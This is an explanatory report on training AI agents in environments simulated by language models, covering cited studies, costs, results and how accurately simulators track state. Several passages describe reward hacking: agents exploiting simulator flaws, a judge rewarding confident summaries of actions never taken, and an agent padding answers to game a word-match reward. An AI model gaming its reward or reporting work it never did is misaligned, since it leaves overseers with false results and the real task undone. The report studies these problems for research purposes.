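# Training AI agents in environments simulated by language models: limits of accuracy and reward hacking

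## What is an environment simulated by a language model?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions, such as sending requests to software, clicking through web pages or writing to customers, and chooses each action based on the response to the last one. The agent's environment is whatever produces those responses. In an environment simulated by a language model, a second language model writes them. For example, the agent might request the record of order 5531 from a shop's order system. No such system exists, so the second model makes up a record in the format a real one would use.

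Researchers build simulated environments because training agents in real ones is often impractical. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists high cost, safety risks and data privacy as the usual obstacles. Mistakes in a real environment also have lasting effects. If an agent refunds a real customer in error, the money has been paid, and nobody can return the shop to its earlier state to let the agent try again.

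### State, action, observation, reward

This report uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The *state* is everything that is true in the environment at a given moment, such as the contents of the shop's database. An *action* is something the agent does, such as calling an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines how an action changes the state. The *observation* is the text the agent receives after acting, and the *reward* is a number that scores what it did. A *rollout* is a complete episode of actions and observations, and the *policy* is the agent, seen as a rule for choosing actions.

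The agent sees only part of the environment's state. It sees an order record but not the warehouse, the fraud checks or the other customers, which make up the *hidden state*. Li, Jin and colleagues therefore describe an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. The dynamics give the probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) of each possible next state, given the current state sₜ and the action aₜ. The agent has to choose its actions based on what it has observed so far.

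A real environment works in two stages: the action changes the state, and the system then produces an observation from the new state. A language model goes straight to the observation. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a family of models for this job, and Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, write the simulator as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ)

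Here c stands for the simulator's instructions, the o's and a's are the observations and actions so far, including the action just taken, and the hat on ô marks a prediction. The right-hand side has no s, so the state exists only so far as the instructions and the transcript imply it. This matters a good deal for a computer terminal or a shop database, because the simulator has to work out the current state afresh from the transcript at every turn. It hardly matters for a search engine, since one query changes nothing for the next.

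The researcher chooses what goes into c. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, c contains a description of the task, the available actions and some sample exchanges. It can also include a starting state (installed software, files, database contents) and an instruction on how the simulation should go, for example that the disk should fill up during an installation. A more detailed starting state leaves the model less room to invent details.

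Many papers call the simulator a *world model*. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "text world model" for any model that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text description of what happens next. That definition includes programs as well as language models.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells a shop that the kettle in order 5531 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent has a tool to look up orders, a tool to issue refunds, and a policy that allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. The simulator's instructions contain the same policy, the specifications of both tools and a sample conversation about a different order, but no information about order 5531.

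The agent looks up the order. A real system would fetch a row from a database, but the simulator has to make one up. It writes that the order was a £42 kettle, paid for by card and delivered 12 days ago. The delivery date determines the right response, and if the simulator had written 45 days, the agent should have refused.

The agent then calls the refund API to refund £42. A real API would check the order, contact the payment provider, record the refund and return a confirmation. The simulator only generates the confirmation, with a made-up reference number, without moving any money or changing any database record. It also has to determine whether the call succeeds, since the shop might require the customer to return the kettle first, or a manager to approve refunds above £40.

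A careful agent looks up the order again to check. The status should now read "refunded", but the only record of the refund is the confirmation a few lines earlier in the transcript. If the agent calls for the refund a second time, that confirmation is also the only sign that the call is a duplicate. A well-built database would reject the call, but a simulator may return another equally fluent confirmation. When the agent writes to the customer, a language model may have to invent her reply as well.

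Actual systems work much like this. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from airline customer service in which the agent requested a customer profile that was not in the sample conversation. The simulator wrote in its reasoning that the profile was missing, then made up a plausible email address, street address, date of birth, credit card and membership level. This was by design, since the prompt tells the simulator to reuse results from the sample conversation where they exist and otherwise "generate reasonable results". The paper's prompt for office tasks has a slot for the task's files, which leaves the simulator less to make up.

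A simulator can invent a fact without making an error. The 12-day delivery date corresponds to no real parcel, but it still makes a good exercise as long as the rest of the rollout agrees with it. Zuo and colleagues make a similar distinction when they score simulators. Results that follow from what is already known, such as the output of a calculation or the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match the real environment exactly. Timestamps, process numbers and pre-existing details that no simulator could know, such as the exact version of a program, need only be plausible and in the right format. Under this scheme, the simulator could make up any plausible reference number for the refund and would have almost as much freedom with the delivery date, but it would have to get the status after the refund exactly right.

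### What a language model can stand in for

In the refund example, a language model could simulate the API and the customer, and also judge whether the agent did well. Li, Inan and colleagues used one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for all three roles when they trained customer-service agents. The roles differ in what the model has to produce and in how much hidden information its output depends on.

An API returns short structured records, and the hard part to simulate is the database behind them. A website returns a page, usually as an accessibility tree, the text outline of buttons, links and fields that screen readers use. A page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), but a click typically changes only a handful of elements. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that some simulators therefore predict only the change, which the system can then apply to the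 previous page.

A simulated search engine has to return titles, URLs and snippets, and its hidden state is the whole web. In the training data of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the search simulator's instructions include the answer the agent is looking for and a ban on revealing it, so the simulator must write results that are consistent with the answer but do not leak it.

When the model plays a person, it is called a *simulated user*. The hidden state then consists of the user's goals, preferences and patience, and no specification determines the correct reply. Li, Wang and colleagues treat simulating users as a separate problem from simulating software, arguing that people behave variably and say less than they mean.

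The *judge* is a language model that scores a rollout or an observation. In experiments by Li, Inan and colleagues, it received the full interaction and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure. They instructed the customer-service judge to fail an agent that satisfied the customer by breaking policy, and the office judge not to accept the agent's claim of success as proof.

### Where errors enter

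An error can occur in the *observation*, when the text differs from what the real system would have shown in the same state. For example, a simulated order record might include a "refund eligible" field that the shop's API never returns, or a total that does not match the prices above it.

The simulator can get the *hidden state* wrong by giving an action an effect it would not have in reality, or by omitting one it should have. Such errors can be invisible when they occur. For example, a refund confirmation can look correct, and the error appears only when a later lookup shows that the order still counts as paid. If the agent never looks up the order, the transcript contains no sign of the error. State changes or results that the simulator reports but the real environment would not produce are called *hallucinated dynamics*.

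Errors can also enter at the *reward*, when the judge passes a rollout that should fail or fails one that should pass. A *false success* is an episode that scores as a success but would have failed in the real environment. Even a careful judge can produce one, because it works from a transcript that may already contain the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrote that a forbidden refund went through, a judge that reasons flawlessly from the transcript will still report that the customer got her money.

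### How agents learn from rollouts

The simpler method is fine-tuning on successful rollouts. A model, often a stronger one than the agent, attempts many tasks in the environment. A judge or a set of rules discards the failures, and the agent is trained to reproduce, token by token, the actions in the remaining rollouts. The observations serve as context, and the agent is not trained to predict them. Li, Inan and colleagues have a single model write whole rollouts, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and the tool's replies. They screen the seed examples for completed tasks, but they check only that the tool calls in the generated rollouts parse and that the tools exist. A rollout with a well-formed refund that the policy forbids could pass these checks. Because the agent learns by imitation, it learns nothing directly from failed attempts, and its training data stay fixed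 as its behaviour changes.

In reinforcement learning, the agent itself acts, the simulator responds to each action, and the reward for the finished rollout determines the update. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) traces the idea back to the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE, which makes actions more probable when they lead to a reward above a baseline and less probable when the reward is below it. A common current version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates the baseline from a group of attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts at the refund task earn a 1 and the rest earn a 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each failure −0.6. If all 16 earn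 the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Because the agent's choices determine which situations arise, the simulator has to respond to actions that nobody foresaw when writing its instructions.

Both methods improve whatever the score measures, which makes *reward hacking* possible. Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in how the reward is produced, without doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective r*, which is what the designers want, from the proxy r̃, which is what the training process can compute. In these terms, reward hacking occurs when optimization systematically shifts the model towards outputs that score well on r̃ while r* gets worse. In the refund example, r* is whether a customer with a valid claim would get her money from a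 real shop, and r̃ is the judge's 1 or 0 on a simulated transcript.

The flaw may be in the judge, as when an agent is rewarded for ending with a confident summary of things it never did. If the flaw is an error in the simulator, the behaviour is called *simulator exploitation*. For example, an agent might learn to call the refund tool without looking up the order because the simulator confirms such calls, even though a real API would reject them. The agent need not intend to exploit the flaw in either case. A single episode shows only that the flaw exists, and researchers must compare the agent's behaviour over the course of training to show that it has learned to use the flaw.

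### Real, simulated and code-backed environments

A third option, between the real shop and the simulated one, is a *code-backed environment*, in which a program or database computes the state changes. A language model may well have written the program. In that case, Li, Wang and colleagues describe the model as the author of the environment, since the program does the simulating.

| | Real shop | Code-backed shop | Simulated shop |
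|---|---|---|---|
| Where the order record is | The shop's database | A test database | The instructions and the transcript, if anywhere |
| What determines the result of a refund call | The shop's own software | The program's rules | The simulator's prediction |
| A second refund call for the same order | Whatever the shop's rules require | The same result on every run, right or wrong | Possibly a rejection on one run and a confirmation on the next |
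| What a further shop requires | Accounts, access and money at risk | A new program, with tests | A new set of instructions |

The bottom row shows why simulators are appealing. They offer wide *coverage*, the range of environments and situations that an agent can practise in, and can simulate environments that would be hard to program. Zuo and colleagues give search engines as an example and describe their approach as trading determinism for generality. This trade puts *fidelity* at risk, which is how closely the simulator's observations, state changes and rewards match the real ones. Code has errors too, but a bug in a program stays in the same place, and a developer who finds it can fix it permanently.

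### Origins

The idea of training agents on predicted outcomes is much older than language models. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) traces it to Richard Sutton's 1991 work and to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2018 trained an agent inside a learned simulation of the video game Doom. Earlier simulators of this kind predicted images or compact lists of numbers, and each had to learn its environment from recorded experience. A language model has already learned roughly how shops, file systems and airline desks behave, so a prompt may be enough to make it simulate one.

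ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, was a sandbox in which a language model emulated the tools that an agent called. Its developers wanted to test agents for dangerous behaviour without giving them access to real accounts and machines. In the same year, ToolAlpaca used several cooperating models in a simulated environment to build a collection of tool-use examples for training. From 2025, researchers used language models in the reinforcement-learning loop to replace the office software, the search engine or the customer, and the number of such systems has grown quickly since. By 2026, the Qwen team had a single simulator for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones.

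## What do agents gain from training in simulated environments?

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of practice, which costs money on real systems. *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of a 12-hour training run in which an agent sends about 64,000 queries to a search engine. Buying the results from Google through a commercial interface would cost $586.70, while renting GPUs for a language model that imitates Google would cost $70.80.

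Some problems remain even with enough money. An agent can still make irreversible mistakes, and training needs many different tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that a person often has to check that each new task is possible. A developer can build a replica of the site, but every replica needs its own tools, data and virtual machines, which Li, Inan and colleagues call heavy and brittle.

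In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo and colleagues say they use a simulator to widen the range of situations agents can train on, not to cut costs. They want it to copy proprietary systems that outsiders cannot run and to produce events that are rare in real systems, such as a batch operation that fails halfway through.

Developers who accept made-up data from a simulator argue that agents can still learn useful skills from it. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather service, where whether Seattle really had light rain on 18 April matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes it the right city and date, and reads the reply correctly. The argument does not extend to hallucinated dynamics, such as a simulator accepting a date format that the real service rejects.

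The test of training in a simulator is how agents perform outside it. In many of the studies below, the "real" environment is a benchmark's own software, such as a replica of a shop or of an airline's booking system, so these studies compare an environment simulated by a language model with one run by ordinary code. The search experiments are an exception because they use a live search engine.

### Turning a few rollouts into many

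Li, Inan and colleagues first used a simulator to write training data. In their method, Simia-SFT, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote 90,000 new customer-service rollouts from about 5,000 existing ones. For office work, they expanded only 76 seed rollouts, each confined to one application, into 30,000 that combined several applications.

They tested the customer-service agents on τ²-Bench, in which a program keeps the airline's or shop's records and a language model plays the customer. Fine-tuning on the simulated rollouts raised the average success rate of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, from 36.9% to 58.9%. That is above OpenAI's GPT-4o (54.2%) and below o4-mini (63.2%), one of the two models that wrote its training data. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved from 23.8% to 49.3% with the simulated rollouts, but only to 35.7% with the seed rollouts alone.

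Most of that advantage came from having more data. With equal amounts of simulated and seed data, agents trained on the simulated rollouts did better on τ²-Bench and about as well on two other benchmarks. The agents may also have learned a good deal by imitating stronger models' decisions, since GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the agent's side of each rollout as well as the environment's. The simulator allowed the researchers to collect those decisions without building a real environment, but the experiment does not separate the benefit of the simulated environment from the benefit of imitating stronger models.

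In Simia-RL, the second part of the work, the agent takes its own actions. After fine-tuning, the agents went through 64 steps of GRPO with o4-mini as both simulator and judge. Scores on τ²-Bench improved only slightly, from 49.3% to 51.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 40.1% to 42.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The office agent, which practised on tasks involving one application, gained more. Its success rate rose from 57.8% to 64.7% on tasks with two applications and from 27.3% to 34.5% on tasks with three.

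### A simulator that learns from recordings

The o4-mini simulator had never practised being an office or an airline. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained their simulator for its job. Their system, DreamGym, starts from public recordings of agents at work, broken into single transitions. A language model annotates each transition with an explanation of why the action led to the next state. The researchers then fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write the explanation and the next state. For a state s, action a, explanation R and next state s′, the loss is

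L = −log P(R | s, a, h, d) − log P(s′ | s, a, R, h, d)

where h is the history of the rollout and d is a set of similar transitions from a *replay buffer*. The buffer starts out with real recordings and grows as the agent produces new rollouts. During training, the simulator looks up the transitions most similar to the current one, reasons about the action, and writes what happens next. It leaves out most of the clutter of a real page. For a shop, it writes a clean list of products and buttons and skips the HTML. It also gives the reward, which is 1 if the agent has completed the task at the last step and 0 otherwise.

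The same model writes new tasks. To decide which existing tasks to vary, Chen and colleagues calculate the variance of the rewards from n attempts at each one:

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

When rewards are 0 or 1, their variance V equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. V peaks at 0.25 when half the attempts succeed and falls to zero when all succeed or all fail, in which case the agent learns nothing from GRPO. The simulator writes harder variations of the high-variance tasks, so task difficulty rises as the agent improves.

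The clearest benefit came on WebArena-Lite, a set of realistic websites that are slow to run and hard to reset. Chen and colleagues trained three small agents, each with two reinforcement-learning algorithms. Agents trained in the simulator succeeded on 9.1% to 14.5% of tasks, compared with 4.8% to 7.3% for agents trained on the websites themselves or by imitating recordings. The simulator-trained agents still failed at least 85% of the tasks. Chen and colleagues write in their discussion that these agents exceed 30%, but their results table contradicts this. The improvement of "over 30%" in their abstract is correct only as a relative gain over the baselines.

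Removing reasoning from DreamGym's simulator lowered the agents' success rate on WebArena from 13.3% to 7.3%, about what they achieved without DreamGym. Removing the task generator had the same effect, and removing the replay buffer lowered the rate to 9.7%.

Chen and colleagues also trained agents in the simulator first and then briefly in the real environment. The second phase used 5,000 real transitions, compared with 80,000 for agents trained only in the real environment. Across three benchmarks, the agents that started in the simulator did better in 15 of 18 comparisons and trailed by at most 1.2 points in the other three. On WebShop, a replica of an online shop, the smallest agent reached 70.5%, compared with 62.1% when trained only in the real environment. The saving is slightly smaller than these counts suggest, because they leave out the real recordings used to train the simulator,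 but the researchers found that 2,000 to 10,000 recorded transitions were enough for a competitive one.

### An imitation of Google

A simulator of a search engine doesn't have to track changes. Sun and colleagues, at Alibaba, fine-tuned Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to return five short documents for each query, in the style of Google's results. The simulator's prompt includes the question the agent is trying to answer, the correct answer, and the word "useful" or "noisy". The documents usually contain the answer if the word is "useful", and are on topic but unhelpful if it is "noisy".

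Changing one word therefore makes the exercise harder, and the researchers raise the share of noisy results as training goes on. At step i of m, the probability of a noisy result is

pᵢ = pₛ + (pₑ − pₛ)(b^(i/m) − 1)/(b − 1)

where pₛ and pₑ are the probabilities at the start and the end, and b is 4. For the 7-billion-parameter agent, noise went from 0 to 75%. Halfway through, (4^0.5 − 1)/3 is one third, so a quarter of the results were noisy. Most of the difficulty came late, after the agent had learned how to send queries and format answers.

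The reward came from a simple formula, not from the simulator. It was twice the number of words the agent's answer shared with the correct answer, divided by the combined length of the two. Sun and colleagues had first tried a reward based on whether the answer matched, but the agent learned to write very long answers to increase the chance of including the right words. Under the new formula, a 20-word answer that contains both words of "London, England" scores 2 × 2/(20 + 2), or 0.18, while the two words alone score 1.

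All the agents then took seven question-answering tests using the real Google. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 8.8% of questions correctly before training and 34.5% after training with the largest simulator. Fine-tuning the simulator helped. The agent reached 31.5% when its simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model that was prompted but not fine-tuned. The simulated documents contained some false statements. In one "useful" set about the 2018 Tour de France, the simulator correctly put Tom Dumoulin second but placed Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. The agent could still earn its reward because the question was only about second place.

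### One small model in every role

o4-mini is a proprietary model, and ZeroSearch needs questions with known answers. Tang and colleagues, at Peking University and Tencent, did without both. In their system, TRUSTEE, the open model Qwen3-8B writes the tasks, plays the user, simulates the tools and judges the result. The only outside material is a collection of API descriptions, and none of the APIs has to work.

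For each task, the system picks one to ten tools. Qwen3-8B generates a user with a personality, a goal and an opening message, and lists the expected tool calls. The agent sees the available tools and the conversation, but not the goal or the expected calls. At the end, the judge gives +1 if the rollout meets every criterion, 0 if it meets most and −1 if it contains serious errors. A separate check gives −1 to any agent that never calls a tool. Tasks have a difficulty level from 1 to 100, which goes up by 3 when the average reward is above 0.5 and down by 3 when it is below 0. Tasks at higher levels have more tools, vaguer users, shorter instructions and a stricter judge.

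Tang and colleagues tested the agents on τ²-Bench and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model makes the right tool calls. Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions, improved most. Its score on one set of single-turn tasks rose from 8.4% to 83.9%. Much of this gain probably came from learning to write calls in the expected format, since the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which has that training, scored 87.8% on the same tasks before TRUSTEE. The base model reached only 7.9% on multi-turn tasks.

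With the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the agent and its whole environment began as the same model, so the agent had no stronger model to imitate. It still improved on all six parts of the two benchmarks, from 39.9% to 46.4% on multi-turn tool use and by about two points on most of the others. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the simulated user and judge having the goal and the expected calls in their prompts, which makes it easier to judge an attempt. That can be only part of the explanation, because the multi-turn score was still 43.0% when the goal was hidden from the simulator. Increasing the difficulty gradually also helped. The agent reached only 41.5% when every setting was at its hardest from the start, and 27.4%, far below the untrained agent's score, when only the number of tools was at its maximum throughout.

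Tang and colleagues checked their judge on 410 rollouts with mostly known results. It agreed with a rule-based scorer 87% of the time, and the scorer marked 72% of the rollouts the judge passed as correct. Some of the disagreements were scorer errors. In a manual check of 20 rollouts the scorer had marked wrong, half were right. An agent can evidently learn from a judge that makes mistakes, at least in short tasks with few tools. The researchers doubt that an 8-billion-parameter judge would be accurate enough for long tasks.

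They also compared TRUSTEE with EnvScaler, which uses proprietary models to write code-backed environments. On the same machine, training Qwen3-8B took 30 hours with TRUSTEE and 170 with EnvScaler, and TRUSTEE scored higher on all six parts. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, EnvScaler scored higher on four of the six. When they trained Qwen3-8B with Simia-RL, its score on τ²-Bench's airline tasks rose from 24% to 38%, the best of any method they tried, but its score on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks fell from 39.9% to 2.0%. Because a competitor ran this test, it may not show Simia-RL at its best, but it is a reason to test agents also on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on.

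### Environments with planned difficulties

The Qwen team ran the largest of these experiments, using its simulator, *Qwen-AgentWorld*, to train separate agents. One experiment, on coverage, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform for scheduling, email, coding and file management. The simulator had not been trained on any OpenClaw data. The researchers reduced each of a small number of real OpenClaw rollouts to a starting state (the installed applications, files and accounts) and a user's request, then varied both to create 4,000 simulated environments. For each task, a model listed the conditions that should hold at the end, and the reward was based on this list.

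The agent was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, and each rollout could last up to 50 turns. The team ran the same training with two simulators and tested the agents on two OpenClaw benchmarks.

| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Trained with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as simulator | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Trained with Qwen-AgentWorld as simulator | 69.7 | 55.0 |

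The general model was almost useless as a simulator, although it received the same 4,000 scenarios. Zuo and colleagues conclude that specialised training explains the difference. That is likely, but the two simulators also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would have compared Qwen-AgentWorld with the same model before its simulator training.

Another experiment used *perturbations*, or deliberate difficulties. The agents learned to use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. The team wrote simulator prompts from real rollouts in which strong models had solved MCP tasks. Each prompt included the starting configuration, a summary of the hidden state (such as database contents and permissions) and instructions for individual turns. An instruction might tell the simulator to occasionally return an error, split a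 reply over several pages, or let part of a batch operation fail. The prompt also stated what had to be true at the end for the task to succeed.

Without these instructions, simulated training barely changed the agent's scores. They went from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and from 21.5 to 24.6 on the 127 tasks of MCPMark. With the instructions, the scores rose to 36.1 on Tool Decathlon and 33.8 on MCPMark. Within MCPMark, scores rose from 25.0 to 42.9 on tasks with Notion, a note-taking application, and from 28.6 to 47.6 on database tasks, but stayed at 17.4 on GitHub tasks and at zero on one group of browser tasks.

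Zuo and colleagues attribute the failure without instructions to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. They conclude more generally that the starting state is the bottleneck, because the simulator is less accurate and the agent gains less when that state lacks detail. This fits the refund example in the previous section, where the simulator had to invent the delivery date that decided the case. But the MCP experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting state. The instructions added difficulties for the agent and also told the simulator more about what should happen, so either change could have produced the gain. An experiment that varied only the detail of the starting state would test their conclusion directly.

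To train agents to search, Zuo and colleagues created 1,000 fictional settings, each built around a database of 300 to 500 rows. One described the smartphone market of 2029, with real brands but invented models. Database queries produced the correct answers, and a language model then wrote questions to match. An agent cannot answer such questions from memory, so it has to search. Zuo and colleagues also wanted to keep the agent from learning falsehoods. A simulator of the real web may invent plausible facts about real things, which the agent could later treat as true. Invented facts about a clearly fictional subject, such as a census of 430 settlers on Mars, are harder to mistake for real ones.

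The simulator's instructions also allowed search results to hint at an answer but not to give it, so the agent had to open pages with a separate extraction tool and combine what it found. The facts in the simulator were all false, but the search habits agents learned there carried over to WideSearch, a test of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with information from the real web. The 35-billion-parameter agent's score for individual cells rose from 34.0 to 50.3, and its score for complete rows rose from 13.7 to 24.2. A 397-billion-parameter agent started higher, at 70.1 and 45.7, and rose to 74.0 and 51.7.

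Zuo and colleagues argue that such results on real benchmarks rule out the possibility that the agents merely exploited quirks of the simulator. The results do show that useful learning outweighed any bad habits, but an agent could have picked up both, and a total score would not reveal this.

### Is simulated practice better than the real thing?

Several of these studies report that a simulator trained agents better than the real environment did. The table lists their comparisons. The averages for DreamGym and ZeroSearch are calculated from the individual scores in the two papers.

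| Study | Test | Real training | Simulated training | What only the simulated run had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Inan and colleagues | OfficeBench, tasks with two and three applications | 60.8 and 28.6 | 64.7 and 34.5 | Detailed error messages |
| Chen and colleagues | WebShop, average of six runs | 64.2 | 62.5 | Tasks adjusted to the agent's level |
| Chen and colleagues | ALFWorld (household tasks), average of six runs | 69.5 | 63.9 | Tasks adjusted to the agent's level |
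| Sun and colleagues | Seven question sets, average of six agents | 33.9 | 35.5 | A planned increase in noise |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | WideSearch, individual cells | 45.6 | 50.3 | Fictional questions, answers withheld from search results |

In every row, the simulated run had some help that the real run lacked. For example, when the office agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a short, fixed failure message, while the simulator, o4-mini, explained that the meeting overlapped with the lunch break. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that such explanations helped the agent correct itself and earn a reward. If so, the simulator was better for training because it was less faithful to the real software. A developer could get the same benefit by rewriting the real software's error messages.

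ZeroSearch also tested a version without the planned increase in noise, in which half the results were noisy throughout training. This eliminated the lead over Google for a small Qwen agent, which scored 32.6% against 32.8% with Google, and reduced it from 1.9 points to 0.6 for a Llama agent. The comparison isn't perfect, because noise in the Qwen agent's planned schedule never exceeded 25%, so the version without it was also much noisier. Even so, the schedule seems to explain most of the small advantage over Google.

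*Qwen-AgentWorld* makes the strongest claim, but its comparison needs the most care because the two agents' training differed in more than the environment. Both agents began as the same 35-billion-parameter model. One practised with a live search engine and the other in the fictional worlds, and the team compared them over the first 60 training steps. The team withheld information only from the simulated results. The tasks also differed, since a live search engine has no pages about a fictional phone market, and Zuo and colleagues do not describe the questions they used for the live run. Both agents trained for the same number of steps, but they got different amounts of practice in each step. By the end, the simulator-trained agent was opening about 4 pages per task, up from 2.5, while the other agent had cut back to 1.5.

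That difference in behaviour probably explains the scores. Live search results often contained enough to answer the training questions, so the agent learned to skip the pages. WideSearch tasks require complete tables, which gives an advantage to an agent that reads whole pages. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can use a simulator to teach a particular habit. Showing that the simulator itself taught the habit better than live search would require a third agent, trained on live search with the same information removed from the results. The MCP experiments had no run in a real environment, so they can't show whether the simulator was better.

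DreamGym comes closest to testing simulation as a plain substitute for the real environment. Agents trained in its simulator scored lower than agents trained in the real environment in 10 of the 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld, by as much as 8.8 points, even though their tasks were adjusted to their level. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the two as on par. Without the task generator, DreamGym's score on WebShop dropped to 57.3%, lower than that of any of the six agents trained on WebShop itself.

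## How accurately do language models simulate tools and websites?

An agent's score after training shows whether its practice was useful, but not how often the simulator was wrong. To measure a simulator's accuracy directly, researchers record an agent working in a real or code-backed environment, show the simulator the recording up to and including one of the agent's actions, and compare the response it predicts with the one the environment actually gave.

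The strictest test is exact match, which a prediction passes only if it is identical to the real environment's output. A program can check this with little compute, but it rejects "refund issued" if the shop's software writes "refund complete". A language model acting as judge can accept such differences in wording, though it may also miss real errors. Researchers can also let an agent finish a whole rollout in the simulator, then repeat its actions in the real environment to see whether they still work.

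Many tests compare only the observation, because that is all the agent sees. Others also compare the hidden state, such as whether the order in the refund example now counts as refunded.

In 2024, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues had language models predict how actions would change the state of text games from a collection called ByteSized32. *Qwen-AgentWorld* summarises their findings as showing that models without special training were unreliable simulators. The newer tests below include business software, terminals and websites. A later section covers how realistically language models play people.

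### Right reply, wrong record

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) scored the reply and the hidden state separately. The researchers began with 191 code-backed environments from EnvScaler, the system that Tang and colleagues compared with TRUSTEE. One environment manages mutual funds, and another handles logins on mobile phones. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the agent, and a program recorded the state before and after every tool call. The researchers then chose 400 of the recorded calls, from 167 environments.

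For each call, the simulator received the complete state beforehand, the call itself and the source code of the tool. That is far more than the simulator in the refund example had. It then had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state, naming each field to add, modify or delete. A program applied the list to the old state, which produced the predicted new state. The two scores for a call are

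Feedback Match = 1 if ô = o, otherwise 0

Config Match = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′, otherwise 0

where o is the real reply, ô the predicted one, s the state before the call, s′ the real state after it, and Δ̂ the predicted list of changes. Feedback Match therefore measures whether the reply is right, and Config Match whether the resulting state is right. Suppose a refund should set an order's status to "refunded" and add an entry to a payment log. A simulator that writes the correct confirmation but forgets the log entry scores 1 for Feedback Match and 0 for Config Match. Neither score gives partial credit.

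Liu and colleagues tested seven models that were then among the strongest, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off. The models got the state right only 10% to 23% of the time when a call changed it, compared with 99% to 100% when a call changed nothing, either because it only looked something up or because the tool rejected it. The table breaks down Config Match by the number of changes, and its last column shows results for a small model the researchers trained for this task.

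| Changes to the state | Calls tested | Seven large models | Fine-tuned 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 99% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 80% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 36% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 44% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 40% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 2% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 8% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 12% |

A simulator that always predicted "no change" would score 100% in the top row, so the near-perfect scores there are weak evidence of accuracy. It would score 25% on the whole benchmark, where the seven models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%. Many of the models predicted no change at all for calls that should have changed five or more fields.

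Accuracy recovers slightly in the bottom row because some large updates are simple. For example, blocking ten consecutive dates in a rental calendar makes ten changes that differ only in the date, and six models got all of them right. Five different changes across three records are much harder to get right.

The models often left out side effects. Among the failures with three or more changes, they omitted a newly added item, such as a log entry for returned equipment, in 68% to 79% of the cases that required one. They also enforced rules that the program did not have. In one example, the agent submitted three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is valid.

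Models sometimes contradicted the state they had been shown. Given a call to complete a task whose status was "in progress", DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already complete, Gemini that it depended on something unfinished, and MiniMax-M2.7 that it did not exist. Real task-management software often checks for these conditions, so the models apparently relied on what such software usually does and ignored the code they had been given.

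### A silent error, step by step

A *silent* state error is harder for an agent to notice than a wrongly rejected call, because the reply is correct and only the hidden state is wrong.

In the mobile login system, for example, the agent calls a tool named verify_otp to check a one-time password. In the real program, this call updates five fields in three places. It marks the verification as done, stores the time, updates the attempt, marks the password as used and updates the session.

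DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini and GLM-5 all wrote exactly the right reply and correctly updated the attempt, the password and the session, but they did not mark the verification as done or store the time. An agent could not detect this from the reply. If a later tool checked the verification flag, it would find that the user was still unverified even though the password had been used up. The tool might then refuse access, and the agent could not find out why.

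Qwen3.5-397B made a much smaller mistake on the same call. It changed all five fields but stored a time 34 seconds later than the program's. No simulator can predict the exact time on the program's clock, so this sample was impossible to pass. Config Match scores Qwen's prediction zero, the same as the three predictions that left the user unverified.

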